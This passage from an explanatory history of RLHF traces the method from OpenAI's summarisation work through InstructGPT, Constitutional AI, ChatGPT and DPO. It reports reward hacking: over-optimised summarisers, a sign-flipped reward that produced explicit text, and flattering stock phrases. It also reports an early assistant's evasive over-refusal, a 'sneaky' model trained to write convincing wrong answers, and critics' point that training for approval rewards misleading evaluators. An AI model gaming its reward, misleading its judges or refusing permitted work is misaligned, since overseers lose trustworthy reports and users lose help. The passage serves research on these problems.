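$$\pi_{\rm opt}(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ideal training would therefore only reweight texts that the original model could produce. The reweighting can still be drastic, because at β = 0.1 one extra point of score multiplies a text's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be right. In the style tasks, the labellers judged only style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea for the penalty from Natasha Jaques and others, who had trained networks with rewards based on music theory and on people's reactions in conversation.

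### Smart copiers

The method worked well on the two style tasks, in which labellers looked for happy or vividly descriptive continuations. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. They also preferred its happy continuations 77 per cent of the time to those of a model whose reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews. A developer without human feedback might well have used such a classifier, so this result suggests that the labellers' choices improved the model. Raising the number of comparisons to 20,000 made little difference.

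For summaries, the team collected 60,000 labels, and the results were odd.

| Model trained on 60,000 labels | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 checked | 26 | 29 |

Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they mostly copied whole sentences but chose which ones to copy. When summarising Reddit posts, the model opened with the post's first three words 28 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "so". The word "smart" may overstate the models' ability, since the untuned model also skipped these openings.

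Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements and did not mention copying. A model trained only on example summaries was accurate in 8 of 30 Reddit cases because it often muddled names and events. But accuracy cannot explain why the labellers preferred the first three sentences of a post to a human-written summary 97 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copied text, which is quick to do. If so, the reward model had learned the labellers' shortcut, much as the Atari agents had learned from people who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

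The labels were noisy. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. The hired labellers agreed with each other and with the researchers only 38 to 46 per cent of the time. The same pool of labellers judged the final models, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that high marks from them showed only that training had fitted their judgements, not that those judgements captured what mattered.

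The team blamed data quality, particularly the practice of collecting labels while the model trained. By the time anyone noticed a careless labeller, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. They proposed collecting labels in batches instead, freezing the reward model while the policy trained against it and retraining it before the next round. This made labels easier to check, but within each round it brought back the kind of frozen reward model whose loopholes Ibarz and colleagues' agents had exploited in Atari.

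In a more alarming failure, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have led to gibberish, because the model would also have been rewarded for drifting away from ordinary language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still kept the model close to ordinary language. In effect, the model trained on −r − β log(π/ρ), which rewarded fluent text that people would dislike. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that labellers should be able to stop a run, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

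### Summaries that people preferred

Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit data again, with larger models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They also changed how they worked with labellers, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and regularly telling them how they were doing. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). Labellers were choosing between two summaries, so guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, and these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

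The team collected about 65,000 comparisons in batches. They first trained the language model on example summaries, then used PPO with a KL penalty to optimise it against the reward model. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only on examples, the figure was 43 per cent.

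Some of the gain came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries and labellers tended to like them. After a statistical correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time. What the model learned from Reddit posts also carried over to news articles, which it summarised almost as well as a model of the same size that had been trained on them.

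The model's summaries were compared with ones by Reddit users, who had added a line or two to their own posts, so the result does not show that the model summarised better than a skilled person. The experiment also does not show whether comparisons are a better use of people's time than examples, because the comparisons took thousands of hours and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend the same effort on high-quality example summaries. Training the larger model with RL took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

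### When a higher score means a worse text

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when policies are optimised too strongly against a reward model. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using different values of β, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them less often while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually labellers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model rated lower.

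The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 to 18 for the final models. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its other summaries had much the same wording and misspellings, and many ended in a plea for help. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but the policy had learned a peculiar style that the reward model scored too highly.

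Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation, and it is a form of reward hacking. Measuring it precisely takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts, trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then trained language models against the proxies. The experiment treated the gold model's score as the true measure of a text's quality.

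For RL, the gold score followed the law

$$R_{\rm RL}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\rm RL}-\beta_{\rm RL}\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\rm KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm init})}$$

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, π_init, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between that policy and the trained one, π. The coefficient α describes how fast true quality rises as training moves the model away from its start, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as d grows. Gao and colleagues fitted both coefficients to their results. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

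The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats. It falls back to zero at d = 7.39, or about 55 nats, and further training makes the model worse than it was at the start. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak moves out to 20 nats and the gain there is 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models also had later and higher peaks, because β fell as the reward model grew while α hardly changed.

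For best-of-n sampling, a method without RL in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the law is

$$R_{\rm bon}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\rm bon}-\beta_{\rm bon}d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. They were more cautious about the RL version, which cannot hold near d = 0 because its slope there would be infinite.

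Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made training settle at a shorter distance from the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. In this respect, the penalty worked like stopping training early. They thought this result might depend on their particular settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a model can exploit its reward model but does not make the reward model harder to exploit.

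The law implies that using fresh feedback to replace the reward model k times over the same total distance would produce an extra gain of βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues derived this figure but did not test it, though it agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues had seen in Atari.

More data also helped in their experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, they prove that no training method can gain more than

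$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Δ is the gain in average true reward, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and nobody can do better than pick the best of those. With 50,000 comparisons and p at 1 per cent, the second term is about 6.9, so a K above 6.9 nats cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 15 per cent.

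Aouad and colleagues found that a law of this form very closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of answers, so they don't establish how well the law describes PPO.

All these measurements leave out the errors people make in judging what they see, because a gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their law covers the gap between the reward model and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They also expected their models to be too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold once models could.

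### Help for the judge

The team had always intended RLHF as a first step towards closing that second gap. A labeller can tell whether a short summary matches a Reddit post, but may not be able to judge an economic policy or a large computer program. In 2018, researchers made three proposals for solving this problem by giving the human judge help from AI.

Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines an amplification operator, Amp(M), as a human answering a question with access to a model M. Training M to imitate Amp(M), then repeating the process with the improved M, should give a model that can answer harder and harder questions.

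In a 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small mathematical tasks. One task is to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 64 times. Nobody has to know the answer for 64 shuffles, because one can find where the item is after 32 and then where another 32 would take it. A model that has learned the answers for one shuffle can help to produce answers for two, then four, and so on.

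The method solved all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a short program split the questions in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break up real problems in this way. The training loop closely resembled that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, except that it had no game rules to define success.

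In debate, two AI systems defend different answers and a human decides which one wins. The hope is that a person who could not find a flaw unaided can recognise it when an opponent points it out. Ziegler and colleagues cite an early 2019 experiment by Ethan Perez and others, in which debaters who quoted from a source text improved a question-answering system's performance on new kinds of question.

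Recursive reward modelling, from DeepMind's 2018 research programme, uses RLHF to train assistants that help a person evaluate another system's work. To judge a large program, for instance, a person might use one assistant that looks for security faults and another that checks speed. Judging an assistant's report should be easier than judging the program, so a person can train the assistants first. If the reports are also too hard to judge, the person can train further assistants to help evaluate them.

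Jan Leike, who took over the OpenAI team from Christiano in 2021, described later tests in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from around mid-2024. One test resembled a single step of recursive reward modelling. The researchers used RLHF to train models that point out bugs in code, and these critics missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT. But when people used the critics to decide whether a program was correct, their accuracy rose by too little to rule out chance, and Leike summed up the result as a "maybe".

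Another test used a method related to debate. Researchers trained an honest model to solve school mathematics problems correctly, a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that looked right, and a small model to tell them apart. As this training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem got better at spotting wrong solutions. When the researchers instead trained the honest model only to be correct, people got worse at it. However, the training that made solutions easier to check left the honest model solving fewer problems than it could have if trained only for correctness.

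Leike also gave a reason to think that unaided human feedback will stop being enough. His team used small models to label data for much larger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The large models clearly outperformed their teachers on some language tasks, but barely did so when predicting which answer people prefer. People differ from small models in many ways, and Leike called this an argument by analogy. The tests of methods for helping the judge are also narrow. They used toy puzzles, school mathematics or bugs that people had planted, and none trained a system on work that its overseers could not otherwise check.

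All three proposals still depend on costly human judgements. A debate takes longer to judge than a pair of summaries, and an amplified answer can require a person to think through many subquestions, so developers need a model to replace the person most of the time. Even in their toy experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a model to imitate the program that split the questions. None of these plans would have been worth trying if RLHF had needed millions of labels to improve a language model, but the summarisation work showed that tens of thousands were enough for one task. Over-optimisation also remains a problem for all three proposals, because a policy can exploit the model that predicts the judge even when the judge is better informed.

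### A method ready for products

Ziegler and colleagues described learning from human preferences in language as important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, they wanted to correct mistakes that training on examples leaves in place, and they expected the method to suit dialogue, where it is hard to define success without human judgement. On the safety side, they wanted a step towards amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated mainly by the benefits of aligning algorithms with what their designers want, both in present-day uses such as video recommendations and in more capable future systems. They also warned that others could use the same techniques to make models more manipulative.

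The team relied on capability research even more heavily than in 2017. It took GPT-2 and then GPT-3-style models, PPO and the KL penalty from other work. Five of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper, including Radford and Amodei, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2.

The method gave OpenAI a way to make a small model write summaries that readers preferred to those of a model ten times as large. This was a clear commercial advantage, at least for summaries, because larger models cost more to run. The method now seemed ready for production, and some members of the team began to apply it to the models OpenAI was selling. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the 2020 summarisation paper, came to lead that work in a separate team.

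## From InstructGPT to ChatGPT and Claude

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and get a continuation back. Customers usually wanted the model to follow an instruction, but GPT-3 had learned to predict how a web page would continue. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story ideas, as a page of writing exercises might.

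In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the summarisation team's method to this problem and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Leike and Lowe led the project. Christiano was also a main author, but by the time the paper appeared he had left for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

### Three stages of training

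About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. The contractors wrote the rest.

| Stage | Prompts | What people provided | What the training did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | An example answer to each prompt | GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers |
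| Reward modelling | About 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt | A model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings |
| RL | About 31,000 | Nothing further | PPO trained the fine-tuned model to earn a higher predicted reward |

Rankings are an efficient way to collect comparisons. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a labeller who ranks nine answers provides 36 comparisons after reading the prompt once.

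In the RL stage, most of the InstructGPT models maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\rm SFT}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\rm pretrain}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the reward that Ziegler and colleagues used, with the KL penalty now measured from π^SFT, the supervised fine-tuned model. The second part rewards the model for continuing to do well at predicting z, a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ sets the weight of this reward.

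Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. Labellers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, more than 100 times as large. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had learned more than the particular preferences of the people who trained them.

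Supervised fine-tuning accounted for some of this improvement, but a model trained with the complete method still beat one of the same size trained only to imitate examples, by about 73 per cent to 27. This comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, because the complete method also used the rankings as training data.

Results on other measures were mixed. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, it invented facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It showed no clear improvement on tests of bias. When told to be respectful, it wrote about 25 per cent fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but without that instruction it did no better. When told to be toxic, it was much worse than GPT-3, because it also followed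 harmful instructions more reliably.

Some faults came directly from what labellers rewarded. InstructGPT answered a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that instructing labellers to reward humility had trained the reward model to score hedged answers higher.

### The alignment tax

The first version of InstructGPT, trained with γ set to zero, did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use unaligned models that were better at these tasks.

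To remedy this, they mixed in pretraining text, the second part of the formula. This reduced the performance losses on every test. InstructGPT then outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, but still trailed it on translation and two reading comprehension tests. Strengthening the KL penalty instead greatly reduced the predicted reward and never fully restored the lost performance.

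Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took little computing compared with pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second). For the largest model, the supervised stage took 4.9 and the RL stage 60, which together added less than 2 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". A safety researcher could use this to argue for more alignment work, and so could a product manager with no interest in safety.

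Ouyang and colleagues presented the work as alignment research because the method was cheap, had a low alignment tax, and seemed to carry over to tasks with little direct supervision, such as answering questions about computer code. It was also a building block for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. They conceded that improving current systems did not address problems that would arise only with superhuman ones, but they valued the evidence it gave about what worked. They added that this approach "forces us to keep pace with progress in machine learning", a plain statement of its dependence on capability research.

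The paper also describes whose preferences shaped the model. During training, labellers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, because deciding when to refuse raised difficult questions that the team left for later. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was "what we really care about". The labellers mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers who wrote their instructions and the customers whose prompts were used in training also influenced the model.

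### Anthropic and the assistant as a laboratory

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, which builds large language models and studies their safety. Its early staff included people who had worked on alignment and on making models more capable. Tom Brown had co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences and was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jack Clark and Amodei had written together about the boat race, and Chris Olah had worked with Amodei on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

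Anthropic explained its approach in December 2021 in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), which proposed building a general text-based assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless" and using it to find out which alignment methods worked. Eight of the paper's 22 authors had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Askell and colleagues argued that researchers should address a problem directly unless they have a good excuse not to. Alignment researchers used to have one, they wrote, because there were no general and highly capable AI systems to study, but language models had changed that.

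Askell and colleagues shared the worry that aligning very advanced systems would be a different kind of problem. They thought the best preparation was to align current systems first, then see how well the methods worked as models grew. Persistent failure would also be useful, as a persuasive argument for more alignment work and more caution about scaling up. By this reasoning, alignment research needs large models to experiment on, and Anthropic trained its own, with up to 52 billion parameters.

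The first experiments used no RL. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a well-behaved assistant, totaling about 4,600 words, and placed them before each user's question. This alone made large models noticeably better behaved. It also lowered small models' scores on programming and other tests, presumably because the conversations confused them, but had little effect on the largest models' scores.

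Askell and colleagues also compared imitation with preference modelling, their name for training a reward model. Preference modelling did much better than imitation when answers could be ranked along a scale, as summaries can, but had little advantage when answers were simply right or wrong, as with programs that pass or fail tests. The researchers expected the quality of RL training to improve roughly in step with that of the preference model, since an agent can learn good behaviour only if it is rewarded for it.

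### Larger models gained and small ones lost

In April 2022 Anthropic reported its first full use of RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Contractors held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and their choices supplied the comparisons for RLHF. Some contractors asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to elicit harmful replies, such as help with a bank robbery or abusive language, and chose the more harmful of the two.

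Bai and colleagues updated both the preference model and the policy roughly once a week, using fresh comparisons from conversations with the latest assistant. Contractors clearly preferred the assistants trained this way. They also preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, though the researchers warned that this result might not hold for real tasks.

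Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on judgements of one did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of the other, because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Training on both kinds of judgement helped, and larger preference models performed better on the mixture.

The paper's most important result for capabilities concerned the alignment tax. The researchers tested models of many sizes on seven standard sets of questions, before and after RLHF. The prompt contained only the question in zero-shot tests, while few-shot tests put several solved examples before it.

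| Model size | Zero-shot tests after RLHF | Few-shot tests after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Worse | Worse |
| 13 and 52 billion parameters | Better | About the same |

RLHF also improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, although the human feedback was about ordinary conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to better instruction-following in general. The difference between tests with and without solved examples supports that explanation. Solved examples show what the questioner wants, and RLHF added little to large models' scores when the prompt included them. RLHF had probably made existing ability easier to use without adding much new ability.

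OpenAI had found an alignment tax on a much larger model, so size alone does not determine whether one appears. The two companies used different tests and training data, and OpenAI's reward models were no larger than 6 billion parameters. Still, Bai and colleagues concluded from their own results that alignment research restricted to small models could mislead. A researcher with access only to their small models would have reported that RLHF makes models less capable. This is one of the better arguments for doing safety research at a company that trains large models, such as Anthropic.

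Bai and colleagues also told developers that aligned models were likely to be easier to use and deploy, so there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". They meant this as good news for safety, and it was, because companies would adopt the method without anyone having to persuade them. For the same reason, a company's use of RLHF is little evidence of how much it cares about safety.

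### Feedback from a model

Anthropic's assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Contractors had rewarded evasive answers like "I can't answer that" because these harm nobody.

In December 2022, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human judgements about harm with a model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution. They hoped to make the model less evasive, to make the aims of training readable and to avoid collecting new labels whenever those aims changed. They also wanted to learn how far AI could help people supervise other AI.

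The first phase uses no RL. The researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model names an app. The researchers then have the model criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from 16, and rewrite it. In the wifi example, the critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the new answer advises against it. They do this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

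The second phase is RLHF with a different judge for harmlessness:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A feedback model reads the prompt, one of 16 principles for comparing answers, and the two answers labelled A and B. The researchers record the probability it gives to each letter as the next token.
3. They divide the probability of A by the sum of the two. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the comparison enters the data as a 75 per cent preference for A.
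4. A preference model trains on these 182,831 comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and RL trains the assistant against it.

In a variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing between answers. This reasoning usually settled on one answer, so the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the assistant trained on them learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which kept the model's preference for one answer but greatly reduced its confidence.

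At a given level of helpfulness, contractors rated the new assistant less harmful than the one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. Part of that advantage may come from the instructions, because the contractors in these tests were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one and the people who provided the older human labels were not. A fairer comparison would have used new human labels collected under the new instructions.

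The assistant could also be over-trained, just as summarisers had been over-optimised. It grew harsh, or ended most replies to provocative questions by assuring the user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model evidently scored such phrases too highly, so a learned reward could still be over-optimised despite the change of judge.

The process still relied on human judgement. People supplied all the helpfulness comparisons, including those used to train the model that wrote the critiques. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group should redraft them. They also acknowledged that handing supervision to a model automates decisions further and could make them harder to see.

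Constitutional AI depends on capability research more directly than earlier RLHF did, because it needs a capable model to judge answers as well as one to train. A model too weak to recognise harm cannot supply the labels. Bai and colleagues found that larger models identified harmful answers much more accurately, especially when they reasoned first. They accepted that the method could work for more powerful systems only if the judging model's abilities grew along with those of the model it supervised, and if the judging model itself stayed aligned.

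### ChatGPT and the other assistants

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before *Constitutional AI* appeared. The company described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same method with slight changes in how it collected data. The main changes were that the training examples now included whole conversations, and that anyone could use the model for free through a simple web page. Safety researchers have long disputed how much ChatGPT's success accelerated AI.

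Some other developers had built chatbots without RL. Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model from early 2022, used supervised learning on people's ratings. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, RLHF was the usual choice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls it the primary strategy for fine-tuning language models before release, and names OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as examples.

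Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and published its constitution in May. The principles now drew on outside documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the use of the Declaration as an example of alignment researchers borrowing from law.

### The same objective without RL

RLHF was awkward to run. A developer had to train a reward model, keep several large networks in memory and generate new text throughout the RL stage, and training was often unstable. In May 2023 six researchers at Stanford showed that much of this was avoidable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, in which a text's probability is its original probability, ρ, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. They turned the formula round so that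 it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because there are far too many answers. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model and the comparisons:

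$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability.

Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, π and ρ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that the person will choose y_w is 50 per cent. If training then makes y_w 100 times as likely as it was and y_l a hundredth as likely, the difference becomes 0.1 × (4.6 + 4.6) = 0.92, which gives a 72 per cent chance. The update for each pair is proportional to the probability still given to the wrong choice, so the weight on this pair falls from 0.50 to 0.28. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce nonsense.

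In direct preference optimization, the developer doesn't train a separate reward model or generate text during training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, compares the procedure to supervised learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with greater stability and simplicity.

Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO again scored higher than PPO with GPT-4 as the judge. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and in the dialogue experiments the researchers could not find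 a PPO-trained model good enough for a fair comparison. These results are reasonable evidence that DPO could match RLHF at that size, but weak evidence that it was better.

If DPO can produce results similar to RLHF's without an RL loop, then aligning chatbots with RLHF depended less on RL than the name suggests. It depended on a capable pretrained model, a large set of human comparisons and a rule for turning comparisons into rewards. Safety researchers had done much to develop such sets of comparisons for language models, and DPO's tests relied on their data, with summaries from OpenAI's team and 170,000 conversations from Anthropic for the dialogue experiments.

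RL and DPO have the same best possible policy, but actual training may not reach it, and the two methods use information differently. In RL, the policy keeps generating new answers, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled, and the reward model scores them. DPO learns only from the pairs in its data, so it needs less compute but cannot discover a good answer and then reinforce it. This matters a great deal for solving a hard mathematics problem, though it may hardly matter for making a chatbot polite.

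The dangers that early safety writers associated with reward remain when the RL loop is removed. A model trained by DPO still maximises an implicit reward, and every mistake in the comparisons carries over into that reward. Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO, and wondered whether a slight decline in performance late in one of their training runs was an example.

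### Safety method or product method

By 2023 critics were asking whether RLHF, which clearly improved products, did much for safety. Casper and colleagues, a group of more than 30 that included Langosco and Hadfield-Menell, distinguished between RLHF as an alignment strategy and as an engineering tool, and called for a critical look at how the two were related. They pointed out that models trained with RLHF still invented facts, revealed private information, catered to users' opinions and were vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

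They sorted the problems by whether better RLHF could solve them. Careless labellers, for instance, are a tractable problem. Other problems are fundamental, because a solution would no longer be RLHF:

- People cannot judge difficult work well. In one study, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, although they had unlimited time.
- Training rewards whatever people approve of, so a model gains by misleading them.
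- One reward function cannot represent people who disagree, and in practice the majority wins.
- A policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did.

Comparisons can mislead even when people are honest and agree. In an example from Casper and colleagues, action A is always worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices its value only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise sees it as worth nothing. B's average apparent value is 4, yet A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model will rank A higher.

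In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) called human feedback "woefully insufficient" for safety or ethics, though they did not dispute that it had improved language models' performance. They argued that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are vague and conflict with each other, and that Anthropic had avoided defining them by letting contractors interpret the words as they saw fit. They also thought that the pursuit of helpfulness creates risks. A chatbot that says "I'm sorry" is more pleasant to use, but suggests feelings that they say it does not have, and some users will trust it too much. People also tend to prefer answers that match their own views, so training for approval makes models more flattering and less truthful.

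Developers had answered some of this in advance. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" and that they had aligned them to a particular group of people, without claiming it was the right one. *Constitutional AI* argued that anyone who deploys a general AI system has to choose principles to govern it, even if they leave them unstated, and that a written list at least lets others object. Christiano, too, had meant simple RLHF only as a foundation for better methods.

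These replies are stronger against some criticisms than others. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that asking a model which answer is "less harmful" settles for the lesser harm. But a comparison only sets the direction of training, and repeated training can move a model well beyond both original answers. Anthropic also scored harmfulness on a fixed scale, and the assistant became progressively less harmful by that measure too. The point about flattery is harder to answer, because it follows from what the method optimises. None of the replies deals with work that people cannot judge, which both the critics and the method's inventors regard as the central problem.

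Casper and colleagues wanted developers to keep RLHF but combine it with other safety measures that fail in different ways, and to disclose enough for outsiders to check their work. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues preferred smaller models built for limited purposes, whose safety requirements engineers can write down. Their proposal rules out general-purpose assistants, so no improvement in feedback could resolve their objection.

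### What remained in use

Commercial developers rarely publish complete training recipes and change their models often, so outsiders know only part of how these models are trained. Anthropic, which has been the most open about the constitutional approach, published a new and much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said it used the document at several stages of training. Open projects give more detail about the rest of the training process. Tülu 3, a recipe from 2024, begins with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO on preference data, and ends with RL on tasks that a program can check.

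## The dispute over whether RLHF research sped up AI

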